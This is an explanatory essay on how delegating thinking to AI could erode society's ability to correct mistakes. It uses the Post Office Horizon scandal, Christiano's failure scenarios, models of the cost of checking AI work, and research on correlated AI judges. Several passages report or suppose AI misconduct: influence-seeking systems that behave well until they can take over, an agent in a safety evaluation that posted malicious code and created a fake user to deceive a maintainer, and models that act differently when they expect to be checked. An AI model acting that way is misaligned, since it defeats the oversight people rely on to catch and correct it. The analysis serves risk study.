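# How Delegating Thinking to AI During Explosive Growth Could Cost Humanity Its Ability to Correct Mistakes

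## What does it mean for humanity to lose the ability to correct its course?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that as AI systems take over the thinking that runs companies, markets and states, people may become less able to notice when something is going wrong and fix it. Humanity could lose control this way without any machine turning against people. Each handover may look sensible, and most may be sensible, so any danger would come from their combined effect. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people want, described such a decline in 2019, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues named it "gradual disempowerment" in a paper in early 2025.

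Cognitive labour is the work of thinking, including analysis, design, writing, planning, deciding and supervising. Delegation means giving a task or a decision to an AI system, whether or not a person checks the result. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, such as comparing suppliers, drafting a contract and filing the paperwork. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. The term also applies to institutions, since a tax office or a company can gradually stop serving the people it is meant to serve.

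Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Many economists and AI researchers discuss explosive growth as a possible result of automating cognitive labour.

By December 2026, the delegation of thinking to AI is well under way. AI systems solve research problems in mathematics, do scientific work, write software and prose, and make pictures and music. CBS News describes in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* how Meta, Google and OpenAI offer assistants that manage parts of their users' work and private lives.

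To correct its course, a society has to notice that something is going wrong, find the cause, agree on a remedy, carry it out and, where needed, undo the original action. It can be good at some of these steps and very bad at others, because they require different things. Noticing a problem requires someone who can see the results, finding the cause requires skill and access to records, and agreeing on a remedy depends on whether those in charge have to listen.

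### The Horizon scandal: a failure of correction without AI

Britain went through all five steps over about 25 years in the Post Office Horizon scandal, which did not involve AI. Horizon, an accounting system for post office branches, recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the postmaster who ran it had to make up the difference. The Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999. The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the computer company that supplied the system, already knew by then that software faults could make money appear to be missing when it was not.

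Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales based on Horizon's figures, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland did the same. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, thinks courts across the United Kingdom likely convicted about 1,000 people, though he finds it hard to be precise. Thousands more were held responsible for losses that had never occurred.

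Noticing the faults was easier than getting them corrected. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived. The fullest account of what happened to their complaints is the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), which draws on an earlier High Court case. A Fujitsu fault record from April 2001 concerned "phantom sales" at several branches. Fujitsu blamed operator error, even though Royal Mail engineers had watched the transactions appear at one of the branches.

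Finding the cause was harder, because the people looking for it did not have the evidence. Postmasters could not dispute a figure within Horizon. They had to ring a helpline, and the Post Office went on treating the sum as a debt. Fujitsu recorded every keystroke and kept logs of known errors. It could also alter a branch's accounts without the postmaster's knowledge, which came out only in the High Court litigation. The Post Office had a contractual right to all of this information. Yet when the defence in one prosecution asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost, since the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make in a year.

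The law added to the imbalance. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in court had to show that the system was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, as the Law Gazette has noted, just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A postmaster could hardly produce such evidence when the Post Office and Fujitsu held it.

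Correction broke down at the step of agreement. In 2010 staff of both organisations discussed a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. A note for their meeting listed, as one possible consequence, that the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". That August a senior manager, Rod Ismay, reported on whether to commission an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that any sign of doubt about its own system would halt all its prosecutions. He also cited the record of successful prosecutions as evidence that the postmasters were guilty and the software sound. In a summary of its judgment in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal observed that each conviction appeared to reinforce Horizon's reliability, which the next defendant then had to contend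 with.

The pressure that ended this came largely from outside. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* reported on the faults, two Members of Parliament wrote to the responsible minister, and postmasters formed a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. An outside firm, Second Sight, began a review in 2012 and concluded that Horizon could be flawed from a user's point of view. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister whose firm advised the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu witness had kept silent about known bugs and that people already convicted had a right to be told. Within weeks Clarke heard that somebody had ordered minutes from a call about Horizon's defects destroyed.

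About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. The High Court ruled in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* on 16 December 2019, more than twenty years after the first installations. The judge found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had left lasting effects, and called the original system "not remotely robust".

Undoing the damage took longer still. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people before it, and held that in the other three cases the prosecution had not depended on Horizon. Progress sped up sharply after ITV broadcast a drama about the affair, Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*. The government introduced a bill on 13 March 2024, and Parliament rushed it through on 23 May because of a coming election, according to the Post Office's *Overturned Convictions and financial redress*. The next day the *Post Office (Horizon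 System) Offences Act 2024* quashed every conviction within its terms.

The Act cleared far more people than the courts had case by case. By May 2025, officials had identified 605 people in England and Wales whom the Act had cleared of more than 2,100 convictions in total, and 101 others whose convictions the courts had already quashed, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). A later *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026), which the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee published, raised the number cleared by the Act to 611. A separate Scottish law had quashed 64 convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's report on its implementation.

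By the end of September 2026 the redress schemes had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, but compensation cannot restore years spent in prison. Families attribute at least 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of each death but regards the connection as a real possibility. Parliament had still not repaired the rule of evidence by March 2026, when Lord Beamish complained in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that a new bill would leave the presumption in place.

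The error was eventually corrected, though late and incompletely, because the Post Office never controlled everything that correction requires. Postmasters counted their own cash every day and could see that the figures made no sense. Some had run branches long before Horizon and knew what normal accounts looked like. Fujitsu's logs survived, and lawyers and independent experts had the skill to read them. The claimants could sue, constituents could press their MPs, and a television audience could embarrass the government. There was also time to act, because the error, though cruel to its victims, stayed inside one organisation while the rest of the country kept functioning and could eventually address it.

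### The argument about AI

The worry is that heavy delegation to AI would wear away these same supports, and across far more of life than one accounting system.

1. AI systems take over most cognitive labour, including much of the work of checking.
2. People then lose sight of what is happening, the skill to judge it, the leverage to make anyone respond, or the time to act.
3. Errors therefore persist, and later decisions build on them.
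4. Past some point people can no longer undo the result.

The "or" in the second premise matters because lacking one of the conditions can be enough to prevent timely correction. The postmasters had sight and, in many cases, skill, but their lack of leverage was enough to delay correction for two decades. A lack of time could also be enough on its own. Over twenty years, growth of 3% a year makes world output about 80% larger, while growth of 30% a year makes it about 190 times larger. At the faster rate, if a mistake took as long to correct as Horizon did, a very different economy would have been built on it by then.

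The fourth premise needs the most evidence, because Britain met the first three on a small scale and still recovered. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who has modelled the erosion of human decision-making, gives three reasons to accept it in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). AI systems would have to hand back the decisions they controlled, people might no longer have the expertise to make those decisions, and removing AI from all the structures that had come to depend on it would be costly and complex. The last two reasons would apply even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

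Humanity could lose the ability to correct its course without any AI system having aims of its own, and without a particular day on which control changes hands. Boudreaux describes a process that might feel like convenience or relief, in which thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate leave nobody really deciding anything. Horizon, for example, had no aims. A sceptic can fairly object that dishonest and frightened managers did the harm there and merely hid behind the software. That is largely true, but it is hard to see how the prosecutions could have run for so long without software that courts trusted and defendants could not examine. A stronger objection is that AI might have helped the defendants. An AI agent with access to Fujitsu's fault logs could have matched them against disputed shortfalls in an afternoon, but only if someone with access had wanted to check.

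### Takeover, seizure of power and job loss

Three other fears about AI are easy to confuse with this one. The best known is a sudden takeover, in which a single system becomes far more capable than people and carries out a plan that ends in catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes this from a gradual loss of control, which is unintentional, involves many systems and has no single defining event. Chin compares the sudden kind to the Chilean coup of 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule, and the gradual kind to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading, which had spread over years, helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares in minutes. The flash crash illustrates how fragility can build up unseen, but because prices recovered within half an hour, it is a poor example of an error that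 nobody can reverse.

Chin also points out that developers can try to prevent a takeover by halting work on a dangerous system. In the gradual case, however, the hazard is generally capable AI, which people want, so most of the protection has to come later, from how societies use it.

In a deliberate seizure of power, a small group might use AI for surveillance and force, so that it no longer needed the soldiers and officials rulers have always depended on. Most people would lose control, but the group could still change course. In the argument set out above, by contrast, those at the top may be as unable to correct events as everyone else. The two dangers could reinforce each other, since a public that has already lost its leverage would struggle to resist a coup.

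Job loss overlaps more with the argument than either of these. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens who pay taxes and fight, and mass unemployment would weaken that dependence. But someone who loses a job can still have a vote, a lawyer and a good understanding of what went wrong. People can also keep their jobs and lose the ability to correct mistakes. Horizon did not replace postmasters, who still signed off the accounts but had no way to contest them.

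### Delegation that stays correctable

Relying on other people's thinking is normal and mostly beneficial. Patients take drugs they could not have chosen, passengers board planes they could not fly, and ministers sign papers that civil servants wrote. These people remain in control, in the sense that matters here, because they can ask questions, switch providers or vote differently, and because others understand the work well enough to judge it. For example, a second doctor can read a patient's scan, and investigators who don't work for the airline can examine the wreckage after a crash.

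Postmasters had no such recourse, because the Post Office required them to use Horizon and also decided whether to believe them. With AI systems, the amount of recourse will vary by use. A programmer who tests an AI agent's code and can switch to a rival product has given up very little. An agency that has dismissed its analysts and can check one AI system only by asking another is in a weaker position, even if the advice it gets is better than before. Boudreaux says that he has in many ways gained agency from AI, because he can now build software he never expected to be able to make. He also sets out his own ideas before consulting a model, because he expects that he will tend to accept whatever it produces.

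## Why would people keep delegating if it weakened their control?

Most firms and governments that delegate work to AI do so by choice, unlike the postmasters, who had to use Horizon. Paul Christiano gave the best-known account of why they might keep delegating even if it weakened their control. He worked at OpenAI at the time and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubted that catastrophe would come as a sudden takeover and described two failures he found more realistic.

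### Goals that are easy to measure

Trial and error works only when someone can measure the result. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that persuade him. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way.

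| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing what they know |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The goals on the left can serve as proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for those on the right. Institutions pursued proxies long before AI, but machine learning can search through far more strategies than any office could. A police force under mild pressure to lower reported crime will probably try to catch more burglars, since that is what it knows how to do. A system that searches every way of lowering the figure will also find ways to discourage victims from reporting burglaries, and it will choose them if they cost less. Reported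 crime therefore becomes a less reliable measure of actual crime as the system searches harder.

Christiano expects the same drift across society. Companies would eventually profit more by manipulating customers and capturing regulators than by serving anyone. Investors would try to do something useful with their growing wealth, and their advisers would persuade them that they had. Legislation would seem to solve problems while making them harder for voters to see.

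For a while people can fix this by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Then the system becomes too complicated for unaided people to tell which repairs would work. They leave the repairs to trial and error too, but that needs its own measure of success, so the original problem now affects the repairs as well. In the end millions of systems pursuing simple targets work against any large reform. People may never agree on when things went wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer.

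*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) cites an objection from Ben Garfinkel, who studies the risks of AI. Since the industrial revolution, societies have used more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. That is good evidence against expecting proxies to fail quickly. It is weaker evidence about the later stage in Christiano's argument, when people can no longer understand their statistics well enough to revise them, because people could still do so throughout those two centuries.

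### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's second failure does involve machines with aims. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. Its developers would therefore see much the same results as from a system that simply wanted to help.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might become roughly helpful before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to be. He thought influence-seeking was "very plausible" by default, and possible, though less likely, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

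Suppressing influence-seeking AI systems would require monitors that could outthink them. If people could not, the monitors would have to be AI systems too, and training might make those seek influence as well. Early on, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail openly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Managing small failures well might even prevent the medium-sized ones that would have alarmed people into acting.

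Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order, nothing happens, and their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

The gradual argument does not depend on this second failure, because proxies can drift even if every system does exactly what its score rewards. Influence-seeking would make the drift much harder to reverse, since some systems would then have a reason to resist.

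### The pressure to delegate

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI research podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people would find it hard to take work back from AI. If AI is by far the most efficient way to do something, anyone who opts out has no comparable alternative, so people would have to agree to opt out together. They may also be unsure whether things are going badly, and by the time they are sure, the AI systems may control the means by which people could have given the work to someone else.

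An example with invented figures shows how competition produces the first problem. Suppose two rival firms use AI agents to make decisions for their customers, and each can either keep a team of people to review those decisions or drop it. If both keep their teams, each firm earns £10 million a year. A firm that drops review saves £2 million in wages. Because it answers customers faster, it also takes £5 million of profit from a rival that still reviews. But it lets through errors that eventually cost £8 million, split equally between the two firms because the errors damage trust in the whole industry. The table gives each firm's result in millions of pounds.

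| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 1, B: 13 |
| **A drops review** | A: 13, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 4 |

If firm B keeps review, firm A gets £13 million by dropping it and £10 million by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets £4 million by dropping it and £1 million by keeping it. A therefore gains £3 million by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get £4 million each, though they would each get £10 million if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Explaining the danger to the firms would not change what they do, because neither has misunderstood anything.

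The outcome changes if each firm has to bear the full £8 million cost of its own errors. Dropping review would then gain a firm £7 million and lose it £8 million, so both firms would keep their teams. But if the cost came ten years later and managers counted it at half its value, the loss would look like £4 million again, and both would drop review. The trap depends on harm that falls on others or comes late. It would not arise if customers spotted errors at once and took their business elsewhere.

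The table also presents dropping review as one big decision, but a real firm would do it task by task. One manager finds that an AI agent handles invoices better than the clerks do, and another finds the same for contracts. Both may be right, yet nobody has decided whether the firm should still employ anyone who could tell if its systems were going wrong.

Competition among states can be harsher, because a state that falls behind may lose a war. Christiano expected that some governments would slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports a conference discussion about defending American air bases and troops against drone attacks, which can leave only seconds to respond. Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, described people starting inside the decision process and ending up outside it. His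 company has an interest in that outcome, but the time pressure is real, and a commander who insists on reviewing each shot may lose the base.

AI companies face this pressure too. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. But Rodriguez also describes OpenAI pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests. So companies can still exercise some caution, at least while they are ahead.

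### Efficiency and autonomy

In March 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued more broadly that the pursuit of efficiency often undermines autonomy, because the gains from efficiency come soon and are easy to count, while the value of autonomy becomes clear mainly in a crisis. He uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, that people or groups could survive and pursue their plans even if others turned against them.

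Free trade is one of Ngo's examples. It brought economic benefits, but so much American manufacturing moved abroad that most US military supply chains came to depend on Chinese production. That dependence does little harm until the two countries fall out. Ngo says economists tend to ask what one more step would gain, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. Similarly, a firm that replaces its reviewers with AI gains a little every year but gives up people it would badly need only if its AI systems failed or its supplier turned hostile.

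Ngo argues from selected cases, mostly about trade, taxes and education, which show that the pattern can occur but not how common it is. A good reply to the trade example is that a government can trade freely and pay separately to keep some factories open. A firm could likewise pay a few people to stay able to do the work themselves, which is what the £2 million in wages pays for in the example above, but a rival that doesn't pay it has an advantage. Someone outside the competition, usually a government, would have to pay for these people or make every firm keep some.

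### How Christiano's account has changed

In 2021 Christiano still expected a slow decline. He told Filan that a world full of misaligned AI would be like one with ten bad employees for every human. He usually pictured a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything, and who cannot find out what is happening or whom to blame. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that AI would enormously speed up most human work within ten years, and about 50% within forty.

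Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* described how people would lose their understanding as AI systems came to run factories, write most code, fight lawsuits and do most of the monitoring of other AI. The less people understood about a field, the more they would have to train systems on results alone, by doing what the AI proposed and seeing how it turned out. This brings back the problem with proxies, because a system can then score well by corrupting the measurement. Christiano did not think such a world was bad in itself. In his optimistic scenarios, AI systems could also take over if they all wanted to, but people would have waited to give them that much power until there was good reason to believe the systems would not take over.

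By November 2026, Christiano was far more alarmed. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, when people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. In the transcript *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

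In September, Paul Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he had raised his estimate, saying on a podcast that the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him attributing the change to AI's results in mathematics and computer science and to data suggesting that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. Christiano stresses that all these numbers are his own judgments and that no model supports them.

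In 2019 Christiano imagined these problems arising as AI spread across the whole economy, though he added that with fast enough progress they would also arise inside an AI laboratory. That is now his main short-term worry, because AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI. In October 2026 he predicted that people would soon find large parts of that work "extremely hard" to follow and would rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026).

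His explanation is still largely that training rewards a high score, which is different from helping people, but he can now point to cases. In one that Field describes, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a safety evaluation. It then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to convince the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

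Such cases support the second failure described in 2019 more than the first, because they show a system deceiving people to reach a goal, whereas in the first people gradually give up control through reasonable steps. If Christiano is right about the next year, there may be little time for a slow decline. Both worries raise the question of whether people could stop using AI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano said in his second lecture that avoiding AI is risky when rivals are using it, and that it could be hard to get people to agree to shut systems down.

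### Does the economics of delegation support the argument?

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more. Shareholders rely on managers this way, and patients on doctors. If the principal cannot fully observe the agent, the agent may be able to get extra pay or do less work. Economists call this gain an agency rent.

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that this research contradicts Christiano. It has found that delegation goes worse when agents can hide information, when results are noisy, or when agents can easily coordinate, but it has not found that cleverer agents cause more trouble. Most models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers would do better with more capable ones.

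Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who founded the lectures, uses a similar image to argue the opposite. He said in Toronto that supervising a much more intelligent AI would be like a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Unlike Hinton's five-year-old, a young monarch has courts, relatives and rival ministers who can remove a disloyal minister. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's case depends on institutions that could still catch and punish an AI.

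When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents, he said it did not. AI systems could gain ordinary rents, as human agents do, and the harm would come later, when those gains had added up to more influence over the future than people had. People might be richer than before even as their share of control shrank. Research on agency measures how much an agent can extract, but little of it covers what the agent does with those gains afterwards.

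Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found only two. They concluded that the existing research neither supports nor refutes Christiano. Hanson objected that anyone can dismiss any theory by saying its assumptions might not hold. His objection is fair, and his own list of what makes delegation difficult offers a better test. AI systems may find it easy to hide information and, if they are copies of one model, to coordinate. But copying also makes it easy to have many of them compete for the same work, which should keep rents down.

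Carlier and Davidson assume that if people could not enforce agreements with AI systems, they would soon notice and correct course by no longer using them. The two-firm example shows why people might keep using the systems even after noticing. Carlier and Davidson concede something close to this in a footnote, where they say that a government at war might gain by delegating despite a serious risk, while humanity as a whole lost.

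### Do firms hold back where errors are costly?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into useful products, and the spread of those products through society. In an example from Narayanan's slides, a language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and the spread begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators slow it.

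If they are right, the pressure to delegate is weakest where delegating would do the most harm, and people have years to notice problems. The example of the two firms partly supports their view, since a firm that suffers from its own errors keeps its reviewers. But a firm's errors can harm others without harming the firm itself. For years, postmasters bore the consequences of Horizon's mistakes. A hospital that fears lawsuits has much more reason to be careful with an AI that diagnoses patients than a company has with a system that slowly misleads its customers, especially if the customers never find out.

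Drone defence is a different kind of exception, because caution there can be dangerous. Laboratories that use AI to develop AI are another, since they do not have to wait for the technology to spread to anyone else. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless or until there is a discontinuity, and that he does not worry much about AI that improves itself. Christiano, by contrast, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

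## Can people check AI's work as its volume grows?

Even a firm that wants to be careful has a limited number of people who can check what its AI agents produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model built around that limit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any thinking a person can.) The paper argues that once agents can do most work cheaply, human checking becomes the scarce resource, and firms will then put a great deal of unchecked work into use.

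### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

In the model, every task i has a cost to automate, c_A, and a cost to verify, c_H:

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

The cost of automating a task depends on the task's complexity, computing power, public knowledge and the private data that firms hold. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost of checking the work depends on an expert's wage and experience, and on how long the quality of the work takes to become clear. That takes milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a start-up.

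A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person (c_A(i) < w). It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than B, the most it will spend (c_H(i) < B). Suppose an expert costs £100 an hour and the firm will spend up to £200 on checking. If the expert's experience, S_nm, is 1, the firm can afford to check only work whose quality becomes clear within two hours. Doubling that experience raises the limit to four hours. Work falls into four zones, depending on whether it meets both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

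| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents do it more cheaply** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **People do it more cheaply** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Predicting how a protein folds belongs in the safe zone because researchers can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI reached it. Catalini and colleagues give two examples of hidden failure: a trading agent that earns steady returns while building up a risk that eventually ruins the fund, and a teaching system that pleases students by giving them answers they should have worked out themselves.

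They then count tasks. The share that agents can do more cheaply is m_A, and the share that people can afford to check is m_H. The "measurability gap" is the difference between them, and the "verifiable share", s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions:

Δm = m_A − m_H

s_v = ∫₀¹ 1{c_A(i) < w and c_H(i) < B} di

The expression in braces equals 1 for a task that meets both conditions and 0 for any other, and the integral adds up these values. The invented figures below show what can happen when computing power grows and human checking does not.

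| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks agents do more cheaply (m_A) | 30% | 100% |
| Tasks people can afford to check (m_H) | 40% | 40% |
| Tasks that meet both conditions (s_v) | 24% | 40% |
| Measurability gap (m_A − m_H) | −10 points | 60 points |
| Tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone (m_A − s_v) | 6% | 60% |
| Checkable part of agents' work (s_v / m_A) | 80% | 40% |

The gap starts negative because people can check many tasks that agents cannot yet do cheaply, but 6% of tasks are already in the risk zone. The share of tasks that people can check rises, but they can check a much smaller share of the work agents actually do.

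That decline depends on agents taking over the easily checked tasks first. If the checkable tasks had been spread evenly, people could have checked 40% of agents' work throughout. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect the less favourable order, with easily checked tasks going first. They argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on early because users could judge the results in seconds.

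Catalini and colleagues also assume that computing power makes it cheaper to do a task but not to have a person check it. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They assume that experience declines as agents take over the work on which juniors learn, which would make checking even more expensive. If experts' pay rises faster than their skill, hiring more experienced people raises the cost of a check, which would weaken the paper's case for training better checkers.

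The most questionable assumption is that a firm must pay for the entire time it takes for the quality of the work to become clear. Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever approves the work remains liable throughout. But a building surveyor charges for a visit and some insurance, even though faults in a house may take decades to appear. Insurers might cover AI errors that are slow to appear in the same way, provided the claims did not all arrive at once, but agents built on the same model could well fail together.

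### Why unchecked work can pay

Catalini and colleagues measure the harm from unchecked work as

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

where L_a is the amount of work agents do and τ is their alignment, from 0 to 1. Here s_v means the checkable part of the work that agents actually do. If τ is 0.9 and people can check 40% of the work, X_A is 6% of it. This work uses up money and computing power, and it looks fine until the fault appears. If the volume of work doubles, so does the harm, even if the systems get no worse.

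A firm's incentive to prevent this harm depends on how much of it the firm has to pay for, which Catalini and colleagues call ℓ. The firm chooses the checking budget B that minimises its total cost, where C(B) is what it spends on checking:

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v(B)) × L_a

Suppose that checking one piece of work costs £40 and catches any error, that 2% of the work contains an error, and that each error does £3,000 of damage. An unchecked piece does £60 of damage on average, so society gains from checking. But a firm that pays for only a quarter of the damage expects to lose £15 on an unchecked piece, so it saves £25 by skipping the £40 check. It would check only if it had to pay for more than two-thirds of the damage. The two rival firms that dropped human review had a similar incentive, but this firm would skip the check even without a rival.

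The same formula also implies that, as long as ℓ is above zero, a firm that deploys more agents has more to lose and should spend more on checking. Strict liability or compulsory insurance could therefore make firms much more careful, but only if victims can trace the damage to the firm, which took the Horizon claimants most of two decades.

### When output doubles every year

These formulas count kinds of task and leave out the simpler problem of volume. A firm that can check any one piece of work may still lack the hours to check every piece. Suppose agents produce 10,000 pieces of work in the first year, and staff have just enough time to check them all. If output then doubles every year while the staff's hours and speed stay the same, t years later they can check only 1/2^t of that year's output.

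| Years later | Pieces of work | Pieces checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 3 | 80,000 | 10,000 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 320,000 | 10,000 | 3.1% |

Better tools would slow the decline. If staff became 50% faster each year, they could still check about 24% of the work after five years. To keep checking everything, they would have to double their speed every year.

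Catalini and colleagues expect firms to fall back on sampling, which can be more useful than you would expect from the 3% figure. If 1% of the work is wrong, a random sample of 10,000 pieces will usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. The estimate would be about as precise if the agents had produced 300 million pieces. Managers who see the error rate rise can stop the system and look for the cause, so sampling can still help people correct course.

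After five years, about 3,200 of the 320,000 pieces of work would be wrong, and staff checking a random sample would find only about 100 of them. They could find more by checking first where errors are likely. If half of the errors were in a recognisable 3% of the work, such as unusually large payments, checking that 3% would catch about 1,600. But rare disasters would still be easy to miss. If ten of the pieces had a catastrophic flaw, a random sample would have only a 27% chance of including any of them. Samples are also misleading if a system behaves differently when there are signs it will be checked, as some models have done in experiments that Catalini and colleagues cite.

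The table exaggerates the loss in one way, because few organisations have checked all their employees' work. They rely on training, references and the threat of dismissal. They also benefit from different people making different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model may all make the same one.

### Can AI check AI?

The main reply to Catalini and colleagues is that AI can do the checking. They allow for this in the model by letting a firm choose the cheaper kind of check:

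cost of checking = min{w × t_fb(i) / S_nm, ξ / K_C}

Here ξ is the amount of computation an AI check needs. More computing power now lowers the cost of checking work as well as doing it, so the measurability gap appears to close. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. They assume that alignment then decays much faster, but they do not estimate by how much. The strength of their objection therefore depends on how often AI checkers miss the mistakes of the agents they check because they share those blind spots.

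Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 1% of errors. Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot. Both then miss that 5% of errors every time. They both miss another 0.3% or so by chance, so together they miss about 5% of errors, five times as many as independent checkers would. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 5%.

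In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this overlap in ten AI judges, language models that assess the work of other models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The ten judges together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives the same figure, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), and implies that no number of such judges could be worth more than about 4.8 independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

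If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.21, about 3% of errors would get past both. A second AI checker is therefore worth having, though it adds less assurance than its agreement with the first would suggest.

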